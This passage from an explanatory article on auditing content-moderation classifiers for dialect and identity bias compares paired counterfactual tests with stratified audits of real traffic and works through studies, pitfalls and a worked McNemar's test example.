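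A filter might react to any unfamiliar text, so they also added random typos to the standard prompts. They kept adding typos until a language model's numerical representation of the prompt was as far from the original's as the dialect version's was. The table shows the results for AAE.

| Filter and prompts | Flagged in standard English | Flagged in AAE | Change with AAE | Change with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
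| NSFW-T, harmless | 15.6% | 32.4% | +16.8 points | 0.0 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | 3.8% | 8.1% | +4.3 points | +3.1 |
| LatentGuard, harmful | 37.3% | 52.4% | +15.1 points | −3.6 |
| OpenAI moderation, harmful | 30.0% | 26.9% | −3.1 points | −1.2 |

The typo test strengthens the case that NSFW-T reacts to dialect. But typos alone produce most of LatentGuard's increase in flagging harmless prompts, so that increase may have little to do with AAE. The filters also make different kinds of errors, and OpenAI's service misses more harmful prompts in AAE than in standard English. NSFW-T's results also vary by dialect. It flagged harmless prompts in Indian English at almost the same rate as in standard English and flagged fewer in Jamaican English.

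The translation is the weak point. To check it, Kim and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate every prompt back into standard English, and found negligible differences from the originals in toxicity and meaning. But translating back can undo a change that was in the filter's input. In one of their examples, GPT-5.4 turned "exhausted" into "tired as hell". If Gemini turns this back into "exhausted", the check won't detect the added profanity.

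Another check in the study raises further doubt about whether the dialect versions kept the original content. On a scale where 1 means identical, harmless prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to their Chicano English versions, compared with 0.56 between two different standard English prompts from the same category. Chicano English also produced the largest gap in the study, with NSFW-T flagging 43.8% of harmless prompts, so some of that gap may come from changed content.

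Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no native speakers wrote or verified the prompts. For an audit, speakers of the dialect should write or correct one version of each pair. Other speakers, who don't know the classifier's scores, should then judge whether the two versions have the same meaning and tone. Auditors should rewrite any pair that fails this check before running the test.

### When the correct label changes too

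A paired test assumes that both versions deserve the same label, but Garg and colleagues point out that this often isn't true. "That's so gay" is a common insult but "That's so straight" isn't, and changing "black power" to "white power" can turn a harmless comment into a toxic one. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

Forcing a model to score asymmetric pairs alike makes it worse at catching abuse. Garg and colleagues trained one model with a strong penalty for score differences between swapped versions, and it missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric swaps. The model also caught 20 comments that the original had missed, none of which had asymmetric swaps. Garg and colleagues expect fewer asymmetric pairs among harmless comments, so they analyse those comments separately. An auditor can do the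 same, but people still need to read the swapped versions.

The correct label for a text containing a reclaimed slur can depend on who wrote it. Chance and colleagues compared how raters judged the same tweets when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur targets and when they assumed the author didn't. Raters judged openly derogatory tweets much the same either way. For other uses, the author's group mattered, but more for some slurs than others. If the correct labels for the same text differ, a classifier that sees only the text must get one of them wrong, and no test that compares two texts can reveal this error.

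Language models tend to make this mistake by flagging harmless posts as harmful. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested five models on posts that use slurs without meaning harm. The best F1 score, out of 1, was 0.36 when the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and 0.72 when the author didn't. Some of this difference arises because F1 drops when fewer posts are harmful, which is likely when group members write them. But the models also flagged a large share of group members' harmless posts.

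### Whether the classifier still measures the same thing

Wang and Song examined the reasons language models gave for their decisions in the November 2026 HateCheck study mentioned earlier. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, yet Hy4 Preview had an 8.3-point gap in missed hate against women, and DeepSeek Flash had a gap of 4.4 points.

The models' explanations suggest that they applied a different standard to women. In Hy4 Preview's explanations, "I really can't stand women like you" was personal dislike of one individual, while the same sentence about trans people was an attack on a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates on which the model missed hate against women. Models' explanations don't always match how they reach a decision, but a moderator who relied on these would apply different standards to the two groups.

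Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4 Preview's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition also lists national origin but not immigration status, and the model let statements through because of this omission, so its gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A site that adds its policy to a prompt should therefore run the paired test again.

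Some of the gap for women may reflect a real change in meaning. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A threat to murder "that woman" could be aimed at an individual, while the same threat against "that trans person" reads more like hate. This can't explain the whole gap, because Hy4 Preview also missed "Women are just so sickening", which plainly attacks a group.

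### When paired tests and real traffic disagree

Paired tests isolate a classifier's response to a group signal, but they don't show how often users encounter the error. In December 2020, Perspective wrongly flagged 52% of HateCheck's non-hateful statements. In the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, it wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless comments from news sites. The model version and settings may have differed, but the gap is probably mainly because HateCheck's harmless statements were designed to be difficult. A stratified audit of a random sample estimates how often the classifier wrongly flags users' harmless comments, but it doesn't control for other differences between the groups' comments.

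The two methods can give opposite results. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) trained a toxicity classifier on Civil Comments. On the comments as people wrote them, it flagged harmless comments about women as toxic 1.28 points less often than those about men. When software swapped the gendered words, the classifier wrongly flagged the female versions 0.73 points more often than the male ones.

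Both results can be correct. Female words slightly raised the risk of a false flag, but the harmless comments about men probably contained more of the other wording that triggers the classifier. Chen and colleagues didn't hold topic fixed, so a stratified audit might have shown how much of the difference came from topic.

The choice of measure also affects which fixes look successful. Training on gender-swapped copies of the comments cut the paired gap from 0.73 to 0.24 points, but the gap on the original comments rose slightly, from 1.28 to 1.52, so reporting only the paired gap would make this fix look better than it was. Combining swapped copies with a training set balanced by gender reduced the paired gap to 0.11 and the gap on the original comments to 0.57.

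### Combining the two

An auditor can connect the methods by making pairs from a random sample of real comments. For example, a stratified audit might find that, on one topic, the classifier wrongly flags 5% of group B's harmless comments and 2% of group A's, and that group B often writes in AAE.

1. Draw 1,000 of group B's harmless comments on that topic at random. The classifier flags 50 of them.
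2. Have AAE speakers rewrite all 1,000 in standard English, and have other speakers check that the meaning and tone are unchanged. A language model can write the first drafts.
3. Score the new versions. Suppose 26 comments lose their flag and 5 gain one, which leaves 29 flagged, or 2.9%.

Rewriting the dialect removes 2.1 of the 3 points. The other 0.9 come from something else, such as what the two groups discuss within the topic. The auditor has to rewrite the unflagged comments too. Almost any rewording will push some flagged comments below the threshold, so rewriting only the flagged ones would exaggerate the effect of dialect. The auditor should also decide in advance whether to keep swear words, since replacing them would count profanity as part of the dialect.

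McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues also used, shows whether the change could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs whose flag changed. If b comments lose their flag and c gain one, the test statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here it is 21² ÷ 31, or 14.2, so chance is a poor explanation. Like the earlier tests, it assumes independent comments, so an auditor with many repeat authors needs the bootstrap by author.

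To compare target groups, the auditor can swap identity terms in real comments and discard the pairs whose correct label changes. The auditor should report how many pairs were discarded, because the classifier may do the most harm on those comments.

If the paired test finds a gap that the stratified audit doesn't, the wording that triggers it may be rare on the site, or something else may offset its effect. The gap is still worth fixing, because a news event could make that wording common within days. If only the stratified audit finds a gap, the pairs probably didn't vary whatever causes it. The auditor should then read the wrongly flagged comments and write new pairs based on what they have in common.
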